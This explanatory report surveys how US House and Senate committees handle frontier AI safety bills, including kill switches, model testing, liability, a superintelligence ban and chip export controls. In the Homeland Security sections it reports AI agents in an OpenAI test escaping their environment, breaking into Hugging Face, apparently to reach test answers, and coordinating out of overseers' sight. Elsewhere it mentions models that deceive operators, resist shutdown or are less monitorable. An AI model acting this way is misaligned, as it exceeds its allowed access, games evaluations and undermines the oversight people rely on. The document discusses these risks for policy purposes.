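John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to bypass the committees by asking for unanimous consent on 16 September to pass a bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI systems. Everett and Gold (2026) note in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that companies, not the government, would control the switch. Unanimous consent needs no markup or recorded vote, but a single objection defeats it. Kennedy said he didn't know whether anyone would object. Kill switches were still only a proposal in December, according to the Associated Press.

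### Cantwell's alternative

On 7 October Cantwell released her own six-point framework. It has no legislative text, and a committee aide told Roll Call that it could become more than one bill. Cantwell chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025, and before the election MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* said she could return as chair if Democrats won the Senate. They did, so her framework is a better guide to the committee's next bill than the Cruz–Klobuchar talks.

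The framework would give the main role to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. NIST would write safety standards for models capable of catastrophic harm, including open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework would apply closer scrutiny to systems that show dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls.

Government testers and outside groups would then test those models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before release. The aide said government specialists would be suited to testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon, because those tests require national security expertise. The aide added that an outside group might be better suited to testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a testing environment.

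Developers would have to give testers the access they need, disclose serious risks and report incidents such as loss of control over an agent. Cantwell also wants a direct line to China for AI emergencies, modelled on the Cold War link with the Soviet Union.

The framework is a large shift from the voluntary standards in S. 3952, which she co-sponsored earlier the same year, to compulsory ones. Enforcement is the framework's weak point. The aide mentioned possible civil or criminal penalties but left them to later negotiations, so it isn't clear what would happen to a developer that failed an audit and released its model anyway. The framework also doesn't settle the dispute over state laws, and Cruz's support seems to depend on that.

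Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat better known for his work on intelligence, has proposed something similar. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), his planned SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models and ban software designed to bypass their safety controls. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that he has also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. The Commerce Committee's claim to these proposals gets stronger the more they rely on NIST.

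### A testing bill from outside the committee

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. Both sit on Judiciary and on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and the bill gives its main task to the Energy Department, which the Energy and Natural Resources Committee oversees. But the Senate referred it to Commerce, probably because it regulates companies that build AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

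The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Its testers would try to break a model's safeguards as skilfully as a sophisticated attacker would, and some of the tests would be classified. They would also estimate how likely the model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary and threats to critical infrastructure.

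Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include source code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer that refused couldn't release its model. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

These conditions are tough, but they fall short of a licensing system. The ban on release applies to developers that refuse to cooperate, not to those whose models do badly. A company could take part in every test, receive a report that its model was prone to deceive its operators, and release the model the next day without violating the act. The report might still embarrass the company or influence a later law. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, and it could consider options including licensing and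 nationalisation.

Some of the drafting could cause problems. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any case where a system acts "contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that answers in the wrong language. The computing threshold would also be hard to update, because the Energy Secretary could only propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve by joint resolution. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models could remain exempt from testing for years.

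The bill requires the department to arrange outside assessments only "to the extent feasible", so the government could still do most of the testing, though Blumenthal has presented the bill as a requirement for independent auditing.

Marsha Blackburn became a co-sponsor in March 2026, giving the bill a Republican supporter on Commerce. The Chemical Facility Security News blog post *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but warned that industry opposition could still stop it. However, Blackburn chairs a subcommittee and can't schedule a markup in the full committee, and Cruz was putting his effort into a different bill. In September Hawley was still promoting S. 2938 as one possible route. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make the process more formal.

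### Judiciary's hearings and liability bills

Blumenthal and Hawley began working together on AI in the Judiciary Committee. In 2023 Blumenthal chaired its subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was the senior Republican. On 16 May they questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the first of several hearings. techyes' *Congress hates Big Tech — but it still seems optimistic about AI* reports that Blumenthal opened the May hearing with an imitation of his own voice, generated by software trained on hours of his speeches.

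Altman told the senators that the government should license the most powerful models. In July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the subcommittee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out a large biological attack. The scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified alongside him. Executives from Microsoft and Nvidia testified at another hearing in September.

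That month Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit those companies. The framework also called for safety brakes on high-risk AI, limits on transferring advanced technology to adversaries, and legal liability for companies whose systems cause harm.

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was an outline, not a bill, so the Judiciary Committee had nothing to send to the floor. The Future of Life Institute's statement that the committee "advanced" the framework can therefore mislead. The hearings put industry leaders on record about catastrophic risk and helped the two senators build an unusually durable bipartisan partnership. But a licensing body would have regulated companies in interstate commerce, so the Senate might well have sent a bill based on the framework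 to the Commerce Committee, as it later did with S. 2938.

Altman also changed his view. In May 2025, he told the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies could release powerful AI. His 2023 testimony is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI would accept on licensing now.

Judiciary has a stronger claim to jurisdiction over liability. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, on the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. The act treats AI systems as products, so that people harmed by a defective design or a missing warning could sue the developer. The Senate referred it to Judiciary. Hawley therefore had major AI bills before two committees, and the chair of each could hold back the bill.

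He has since proposed a more specific liability bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers, according to Crowell & Moring. Under existing law, a court might struggle to decide who is responsible when an agent breaks into a computer without being told to.

Liability gives developers a financial reason to be careful without requiring officials to judge each model in advance. It works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for. It does much less to prevent an accident that could kill thousands of people, since the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Liability therefore complements testing before release but can't replace it.

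### Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security and federal operations. Its clearest vote on AI concerned the government's own purchases. In 2024 it approved S. 4495, the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to evaluate and test AI systems according to their risk and would have banned the most dangerous uses. The bill didn't become law. It would have affected frontier developers only as suppliers, but the federal government is a large enough customer that its conditions could have influenced how companies test their products.

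The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act dealt more directly with catastrophic risk. It would have required developers to evaluate their models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and to safeguard against them. The Future of Life Institute's guide lists it among the bills that this committee advanced. But Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, so the committee is very unlikely to have voted on it. The guide also describes the Blumenthal–Hawley framework as "advanced", though it was never a bill. It's safer to count the act as introduced but not reported out of committee.

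The committee dealt with frontier safety most directly through an investigation. According to Representative Casar's office, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test in July 2026 used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and might have held the test's answers. The agents had coordinated through a message board they created, and OpenAI appears to have learned of the break-in only days later.

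Hawley chairs the committee's Subcommittee on Disaster Management. He announced an inquiry into the incident and OpenAI's handling of it in a letter to Altman, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* dates to 9 September. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that he asked 16 questions and requested a wide range of internal documents by 1 October. He thought it "reckless" that OpenAI hadn't taken more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue.

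Hawley also objected that OpenAI had redacted important details from its public report and given outside investigators too little information. OpenAI told CyberScoop (*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*) that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account of what happened and how it was strengthening its security. Both could be right, since a detailed report can still leave out what investigators most want to know. The internal documents would help show whether the omissions mattered.

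Hawley would need a subpoena to compel OpenAI to hand them over, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the chair of the full committee can now issue one without the senior Democrat's agreement. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has that power until January, when Hawley will also lose his chairmanship. A Democrat will then decide whether to continue any unfinished inquiry. Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, is leaving the Senate, which makes that decision harder to predict.

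Senator Blumenthal sent Altman a separate letter on 9 September, with answers due on the 24th. The letter alleges that the rogue activity went well beyond what OpenAI had acknowledged (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had missed the posts, whether it had known about the site since June, and why outside auditors had received data from only one week.

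He also asked about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. OpenAI had disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models, meaning its reasoning would be harder for people to follow. Blumenthal asked whether certain technical changes would make a similar investigation harder in future, and why OpenAI had released the model so soon after the break-in.

His evidence varies in strength. The account of the message board comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and took part in the outside investigation. The only source he cites for the claim that agents had abused still more websites is a thread on Hacker News, an online forum. The letter is a good list of questions that a committee with subpoena power could ask, but it doesn't establish the answers.

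### Sanders and the ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has made the most restrictive proposal. On 23 September 2026, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, released a bill to ban superintelligence, which nobody is known to have built. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill covers AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity.

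The bill would also affect existing developers immediately by pausing work on advanced AI until Congress created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

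Another provision would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring list further criteria in the bill's definition of superintelligence, such as gaining unauthorised access to secure systems and continuing to operate when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents arguably gained such access at Hugging Face. If one such ability were enough to trigger the ban, it could reach models that companies already use.

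Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about medical uses. Some people in the technology industry told him that a pause in one country made no sense without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who will take Peters's seat, has published a framework that builds on the ban and adds a second ban, on AI systems that design more capable successors.

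The bill had no number on the day Sanders released it, and its contents fall under more than one committee's jurisdiction. Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs handles the organisation of the executive branch and could claim a bill that creates a department. Commerce could claim it because it restricts developers.

WFTV reports that Sanders is likely to chair the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, whose subjects include public health and employment. He could hold hearings there on AI-assisted pandemics or job losses and summon company executives to testify, but he would probably have to persuade another chair to hold a committee vote on the ban itself. If that chair is Cantwell, she would weigh the ban against her own framework, which would regulate frontier development but not pause it.

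## Which House committees handle the safety of frontier models?

Two committees do most of the House's work on frontier model safety. The Science, Space, and Technology Committee covers research, measurement and NIST, so its bills mostly set out how the government should test AI systems. The Energy and Commerce Committee covers business regulation, so it receives most of the bills that would require developers to test their models or report incidents. The Science Committee has approved many AI bills with little dissent, while Energy and Commerce has moved more slowly on bills that would impose requirements on companies.

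Three other committees have smaller roles. Homeland Security has a bill on shutting down dangerous systems, and Oversight and Government Reform has the House version of the Sanders superintelligence ban. Judiciary has had little formal part in the main frontier bills.

### Science, Space, and Technology

The Science Committee began with hearings in 2023. In June its witnesses, including Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue, discussed how AI could serve the national interest. In October two of its subcommittees heard testimony on managing AI's risks, including the voluntary guidance NIST published that January.

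On 11 September 2024 the committee approved nine AI bills. Axios (2024) lists several that dealt with education, small business and the AI workforce. The most relevant to frontier models was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497, which would have given NIST a permanent centre to do much of the AI Safety Institute's work. Later that month the committee approved the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9720, which would have had NIST add AI flaws to its national database of software vulnerabilities. Both bills lapsed in January 2025.

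The committee returned to both ideas on 25 June 2026, when it approved ten AI bills, eight unanimously and two with one vote against. It voted 29–0 for the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026), which would write CAISI into law. The House had referred that bill only to the Science Committee, so no other committee has to act before it goes to the floor.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is at least twice what Congress gave the centre for fiscal 2026, which was at most $10 million, but a fifth of what the Great American AI Act draft proposed three weeks earlier.

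Jay Obernolte, who sponsored both, called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew them. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also wanted more money but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. Both men put off the decision until the bill is closer to a floor vote.

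Three of the amendments members adopted could make CAISI more useful against loss of control. According to the House Science Committee's record of the markup, Bill Foster of Illinois added work on standards for AI agents. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina added research into how models reach their outputs. George Whitesides of California directed CAISI to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, where AI systems do the work of improving AI. All three members are Democrats, and their amendments passed by voice vote.

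Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, offered the substitute text for H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. It would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, collect voluntary reports of AI vulnerabilities and failures in a national database. H.R. 6461, the READ AI Models Act, would have NIST design voluntary templates for documenting how developers build and evaluate their models.

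These votes are weak evidence that the House would support binding safety rules, because a member can vote for a better database or a larger testing centre without placing much burden on any developer. The markup became less friendly when it turned to data centres. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on measuring their energy and water use if she offered an amendment about nearby communities. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026) that Republicans had defeated some Democratic priorities and kept others from being considered.

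Saxena (2026) writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena counts eleven bills approved in July, but the committee's record shows ten in June.

On 18 February, committee Republicans Babin and Obernolte had also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, to review the federal and state rules that apply to AI. MeriTalk reports that they wanted the review to cover general laws that could apply to AI as well as AI-specific ones, and to identify gaps and overlaps. Supporters of preemption could use the overlaps to argue for a single standard, and supporters of regulation could use the gaps to argue that current law is too weak. The request is therefore less partisan than it might seem coming from two Republicans, and bipartisan AI groups in both chambers had already recommended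 such a review.

### Lofgren's plans for Science

Lofgren is in line to take over as chair in January. Her main oversight target is the Trump administration's cuts to federal science, including withheld grants and the loss of research staff. She told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*) that her legislative priorities would be quantum technology, fusion and AI. She expected politics to make AI the hardest, although the committee has usually handled all three with bipartisan support.

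Lofgren was still trying to finish the committee's pending legislation this year, and hoped to move it next year if that failed. The committee has already approved AI bills including H.R. 9363. Since she and Obernolte both want CAISI in law, the change of party may matter less here than on most committees. It could have more effect on how tightly the law directs spending. Lofgren wants bills to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent", because she thinks agencies have diverted funds from the purposes Congress assigned. If she applied that to CAISI, the Commerce Department would find it harder to spend model-testing money on something else.

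### Energy and Commerce

Energy and Commerce can write rules for AI developers because its jurisdiction includes interstate commerce and consumer protection. It has considered federal rules and resisted state regulation. In May 2025 its Republicans approved the original version of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate later removed from the budget bill.

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put data privacy first. In February 2025 he set up a working group of Republican members to develop a national privacy law, and the group asked the public how that law should deal with state AI rules. If he hopes to advance further AI legislation after privacy, he has to do it before 3 January, when he loses control of the committee's agenda.

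The House Energy and Commerce Committee's clearest hearing on catastrophic risk was on 17 December 2025, when its Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee examined how AI might change biological threats. The committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) quotes the subcommittee's chair, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, as praising AI's value for drug discovery and asking whether existing safeguards were still adequate.

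One witness, Dr Pannu, said Congress could directly make gene synthesis screening mandatory. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check whether a customer was asking for a dangerous sequence. This safeguard works even if an AI model has already helped someone design a pathogen, because that person still needs the physical material. Pannu also noted that the White House hadn't released its promised policy defining dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful.

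Another witness, Mr McKnight, described AI tools that analyse DNA from airports and other places to find unfamiliar pathogens or signs of genetic engineering. Screening and detection could both reduce the harm from a dangerous model, but neither requires the model's developer to do anything. The hearing therefore covered an important part of catastrophic risk but mostly did not address model regulation.

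Several bills that would regulate developers are now pending in the committee, including the FRONTIER Act. Saxena reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on that bill in November. On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would go further in one respect by making government review a normal condition of release.

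Under the review process described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying it after a major modification. The developer would also provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

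Trump's June order also mentions 30 days of government access, but makes it voluntary for developers. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill is stricter than both the order and the Senate's Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, since a developer couldn't take the test, do badly and release the model anyway. The bill's weak point is its deadline, because an agency with too few testers could lose its power over a model by working slowly.

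### Pallone and the data centre moratorium

Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to replace Guthrie as chair. His best-known position on AI is his support for a national data centre moratorium, and *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026) describes him as one of the highest-ranking lawmakers to support one. By late July he had attached a condition, saying that data centre construction should stop unless AI had guardrails (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*).

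The condition makes the moratorium look partly like a bargaining position. A developer that needs more computing power might accept safety rules in exchange for permission to keep building. But "guardrails" could also mean protection from higher electricity bills, so it's unclear from Pallone's position which model tests he would support. A moratorium would be a crude way to reduce catastrophic risk. It would slow the training of larger models, but it would restrict hospitals' data centres along with OpenAI's. Companies could also still release untested models trained on existing computers.

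AI will compete with other subjects for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's time. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Democrats to examine the Federal Communications Commission, broadband grants and the fund that supports rural telephone and internet service. Citing the law firm Kelley Drye, Keith also reports that eight Republicans and four Democrats are leaving the committee, so many new members will need briefings on AI.

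### What can each committee do alone?

The boundary between the two committees is easiest to see where their bills deal with the same problem.

| Problem | Science Committee | Energy and Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | CAISI studies models and develops standards (H.R. 9363) | Developers submit models for NSA review before release (American AI Security Act) |
| Incidents | NIST collects voluntary reports (H.R. 9333) | Developers must report critical incidents (FRONTIER Act) |
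| Documentation | NIST designs voluntary templates (H.R. 6461) | Developers must publish a report on each new model (FRONTIER Act) |

Good regulation of frontier models probably needs work from both the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. Suppose CAISI found that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. If Congress had passed only the Science Committee's bills, CAISI could warn the developer and improve its standards, but those bills wouldn't give it clear power to stop the release. If Congress had passed only a bill from Energy and Commerce, the developer might have to show that the model was safe, but the government might lack a reliable way to check.

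The Science Committee depends more on Energy and Commerce than the reverse. Energy and Commerce can assign testing to an organisation other than CAISI. The American AI Security Act uses the NSA, so the House referred it to both Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence Committee. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verification organisations. Science can't avoid Energy and Commerce in a similar way, because almost any duty it placed on developers would give Energy and Commerce a claim to the bill.

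Gottheimer and Lawler have proposed bills on both sides of the boundary. Two months before their bill on NSA reviews, they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes as a plan for NIST guidelines on keeping track of AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring their actions. That bill would most likely go to the Science Committee and could pass easily, but its effect would depend on whether companies followed the guidelines.

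Splitting the Great American AI Act draft let its easier parts move first. The Science Committee approved the bill on CAISI three weeks after Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft. But the popular measures no longer help pass the difficult ones, because members who want a stronger CAISI can now vote for it without accepting preemption or mandatory audits.

Obernolte suggested in September that the House could recombine the pieces for a floor vote in December. He would have to reconcile his own bills, because H.R. 9363 makes CAISI the centre of federal testing while the FRONTIER Act gives its main powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Also in September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, who had said Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards.

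### Homeland Security

The House Homeland Security Committee deals with frontier AI mainly as a cyber threat. On 17 December 2025, the same day as the biosecurity hearing, two of its subcommittees heard from Logan Graham of Anthropic after the company disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude in cyberattacks. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, has since told MeriTalk that defenders must be able to use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before adversaries exploit them (*Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*).

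The committee also has the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to require companies to remain able to stop their systems. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system offered to others is covered only if its operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

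Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. DHS could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Rep. Ted Lieu's office adds that DHS could choose milder steps, such as limiting access, and that companies would have to preserve evidence, including model weights. The maximum daily fine would be $2 million, or $20 million for a company that ignored an emergency order.

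This gives the government far more control than John Kennedy's kill switch proposal in the Senate, which leaves the company in control of the switch. But the House bill might not cover an event that helped inspire it, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during an internal test. The bill's definition of an incident excludes events in structured testing, and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. OpenAI hadn't released the model the agents used. A lawyer could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents reached another company's computers, but that wouldn't address the model being unreleased. The sponsors could fix both gaps by covering internal use and by counting any test that affects outside systems as an incident.

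Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends. If it doesn't pass, he will be well placed to press for it again, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would probably go to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Oversight and Judiciary

Greg Casar introduced the House version of the superintelligence ban, H.R. 10538, on 24 September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House referred it to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee, and the Senate referred the Sanders version, S. 5493, to the Commerce Committee. The House referral fits the bill's plan for a new AI department, since Oversight handles the organisation of the executive branch.

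The House bill generally applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. During the bill's pause on advanced AI development, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune those systems. Under a strict reading, the pause could stop a company from fixing a safety flaw in an existing model if the fix required more training. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

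The committee's other relevant bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), is much narrower. It would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill concerns how the government uses AI, so it would do little about dangerous models from American companies.

The Oversight Committee may matter more for its investigations under Robert Garcia, its likely next chair. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats' oversight agenda includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents. An inquiry couldn't require companies to improve those disclosures, which would take a bill from another committee.

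The Judiciary Committee has done less on frontier safety. One of its subcommittees covers artificial intelligence, along with courts, intellectual property and the internet. In September 2025 that subcommittee held a hearing on whether a national standard should replace state AI laws. The committee could do more through liability law, where its claim to jurisdiction is strongest, but the House did not refer any part of the FRONTIER Act to it.

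One of its members, Pramila Jayapal of Washington, has a much more ambitious plan. Her National AI Charter Act would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, and smaller ones to get a charter from a new federal authority. Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan is a framework, not an introduced bill, and that it doesn't define "AI company". Depending on the definition, the law could cover five frontier developers or thousands of businesses that use their models.

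### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026 two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, whose full name is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. Mark Warner's planned Senate bill has the same short name, but the House sponsors didn't present the two as companion bills in their announcement.

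*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models. Maloy said it would have outsiders check the companies' work. The bill would also include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections.

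In March, Jacobs and Beyer joined Lawler in introducing an earlier, more modest proposal, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which concerned what developers disclose about how they build and train their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). The new outline adds outside checks and a power to intervene, which matter more when a company is open about a danger but unwilling to fix it.

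The sponsors haven't introduced the bill, so the House hasn't referred it to any committee. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text and working with "committees of jurisdiction", without naming them. Energy and Commerce would almost certainly be the primary committee, since the bill would place duties and penalties on companies. Science would have a good claim to a referral if CAISI or NIST carried out the federal evaluations in the bill's title. Judiciary could also seek one if the final text gave courts a special role in reviewing emergency orders.

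None of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors sits on Energy and Commerce, so they will need Pallone's help, and he will have other bills to choose from. Trahan published the summary of her FRONTIER Act rewrite on the same day as their outline, and Lieu's planned testing bill would also let states go further than the federal standard. Trahan has the advantage of sitting on the committee, but her rewrite may lack a Republican sponsor who accepts stricter state laws, which the SAFE AI Act has in Maloy.

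## Which committees handle chips, defence and intelligence?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle chip exports. The two Armed Services Committees oversee military AI and write the annual defence bill, the NDAA. The two Intelligence Committees oversee the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other spy agencies.

Chip bills have come closer to becoming law than any bill regulating frontier models. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip export bills in the fiscal 2027 NDAA, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

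### Why the chambers use different committees

Senate Rule XXV gives the Banking Committee "export controls", export promotion, and "economic stabilization and defense production". The Senate therefore groups export controls with economic policy, while the House treats them as foreign policy. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which otherwise resembles House Foreign Affairs, has no jurisdiction over the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as the Future of Life Institute points out.

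This split dates back to at least 2001, when Congress tried to rewrite export law. Senate Banking approved its version by 19 votes to 1. In the House, International Relations (as Foreign Affairs was then called) amended a separate bill and Armed Services then amended it further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 2001*. Congress passed the current law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019, so putting chip controls in a defence bill has a precedent.

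A chip bill therefore needs support from the chairs of two committees that have little else in common, and a company that loses badly in one committee can still win in the other. On 3 December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and then talked privately with the Republicans on Senate Banking. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that some of the senators found the meeting productive, though John Kennedy of Louisiana remained sceptical. The committee's Democrats, who weren't included, wanted Huang to testify in public. He did so exactly a year later, when circumstances were much worse for Nvidia.

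The Banking Committee could also have a role in frontier AI safety through its jurisdiction over "defense production". If a bill amended the Defense Production Act to restore or expand the reporting that Joe Biden required of developers under that act, there would be a good case for sending it to Banking.

### Do chip controls reduce catastrophic risk?

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. Governments can count and track chips more easily than they can inspect software, and an American testing law doesn't apply to laboratories in China. Limiting chip sales is therefore one of the few ways Congress can affect what foreign developers build. With less computing power, a Chinese company should take longer to produce a model that could carry out a major cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

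Most of the bills' supporters in Congress make a simpler argument about military rivalry. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs, told a hearing in January 2026 that AI improves other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". He also said that the outcome of the race directly affects American military competitiveness, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026).

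This argument only partly overlaps with concern about catastrophe. A bigger lead could give American developers more time for safety work, but the chip bills don't require them to use it that way. Many people also fear the feedback that Mast describes in self-improving systems, whoever builds them. Chip controls wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

Nvidia disputes that the controls work. Huang said in December 2025 that he supported export control, but that the restrictions hadn't slowed China's progress in AI. Nvidia and AMD also argue that tighter rules could speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). An opinion article, The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, calls this opponents'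 strongest remaining argument, because keeping Nvidia out of China would give its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market.

Huang's first claim is weaker than it sounds, because China's progress doesn't show what well-enforced controls would achieve. Smugglers brought some chips into China, and Chinese developers rented others in foreign data centres. The argument about Huawei is stronger, but Chinese companies' interest in buying Nvidia's chips suggests that domestic ones weren't yet an adequate substitute. Controls might well slow Chinese developers for several years and leave China less dependent on American technology afterwards.

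Mast's own bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would have the Director of National Intelligence determine whether China would reduce its own chip production if it could buy American chips. But the bill as introduced would have suspended sales before anyone had made that assessment.

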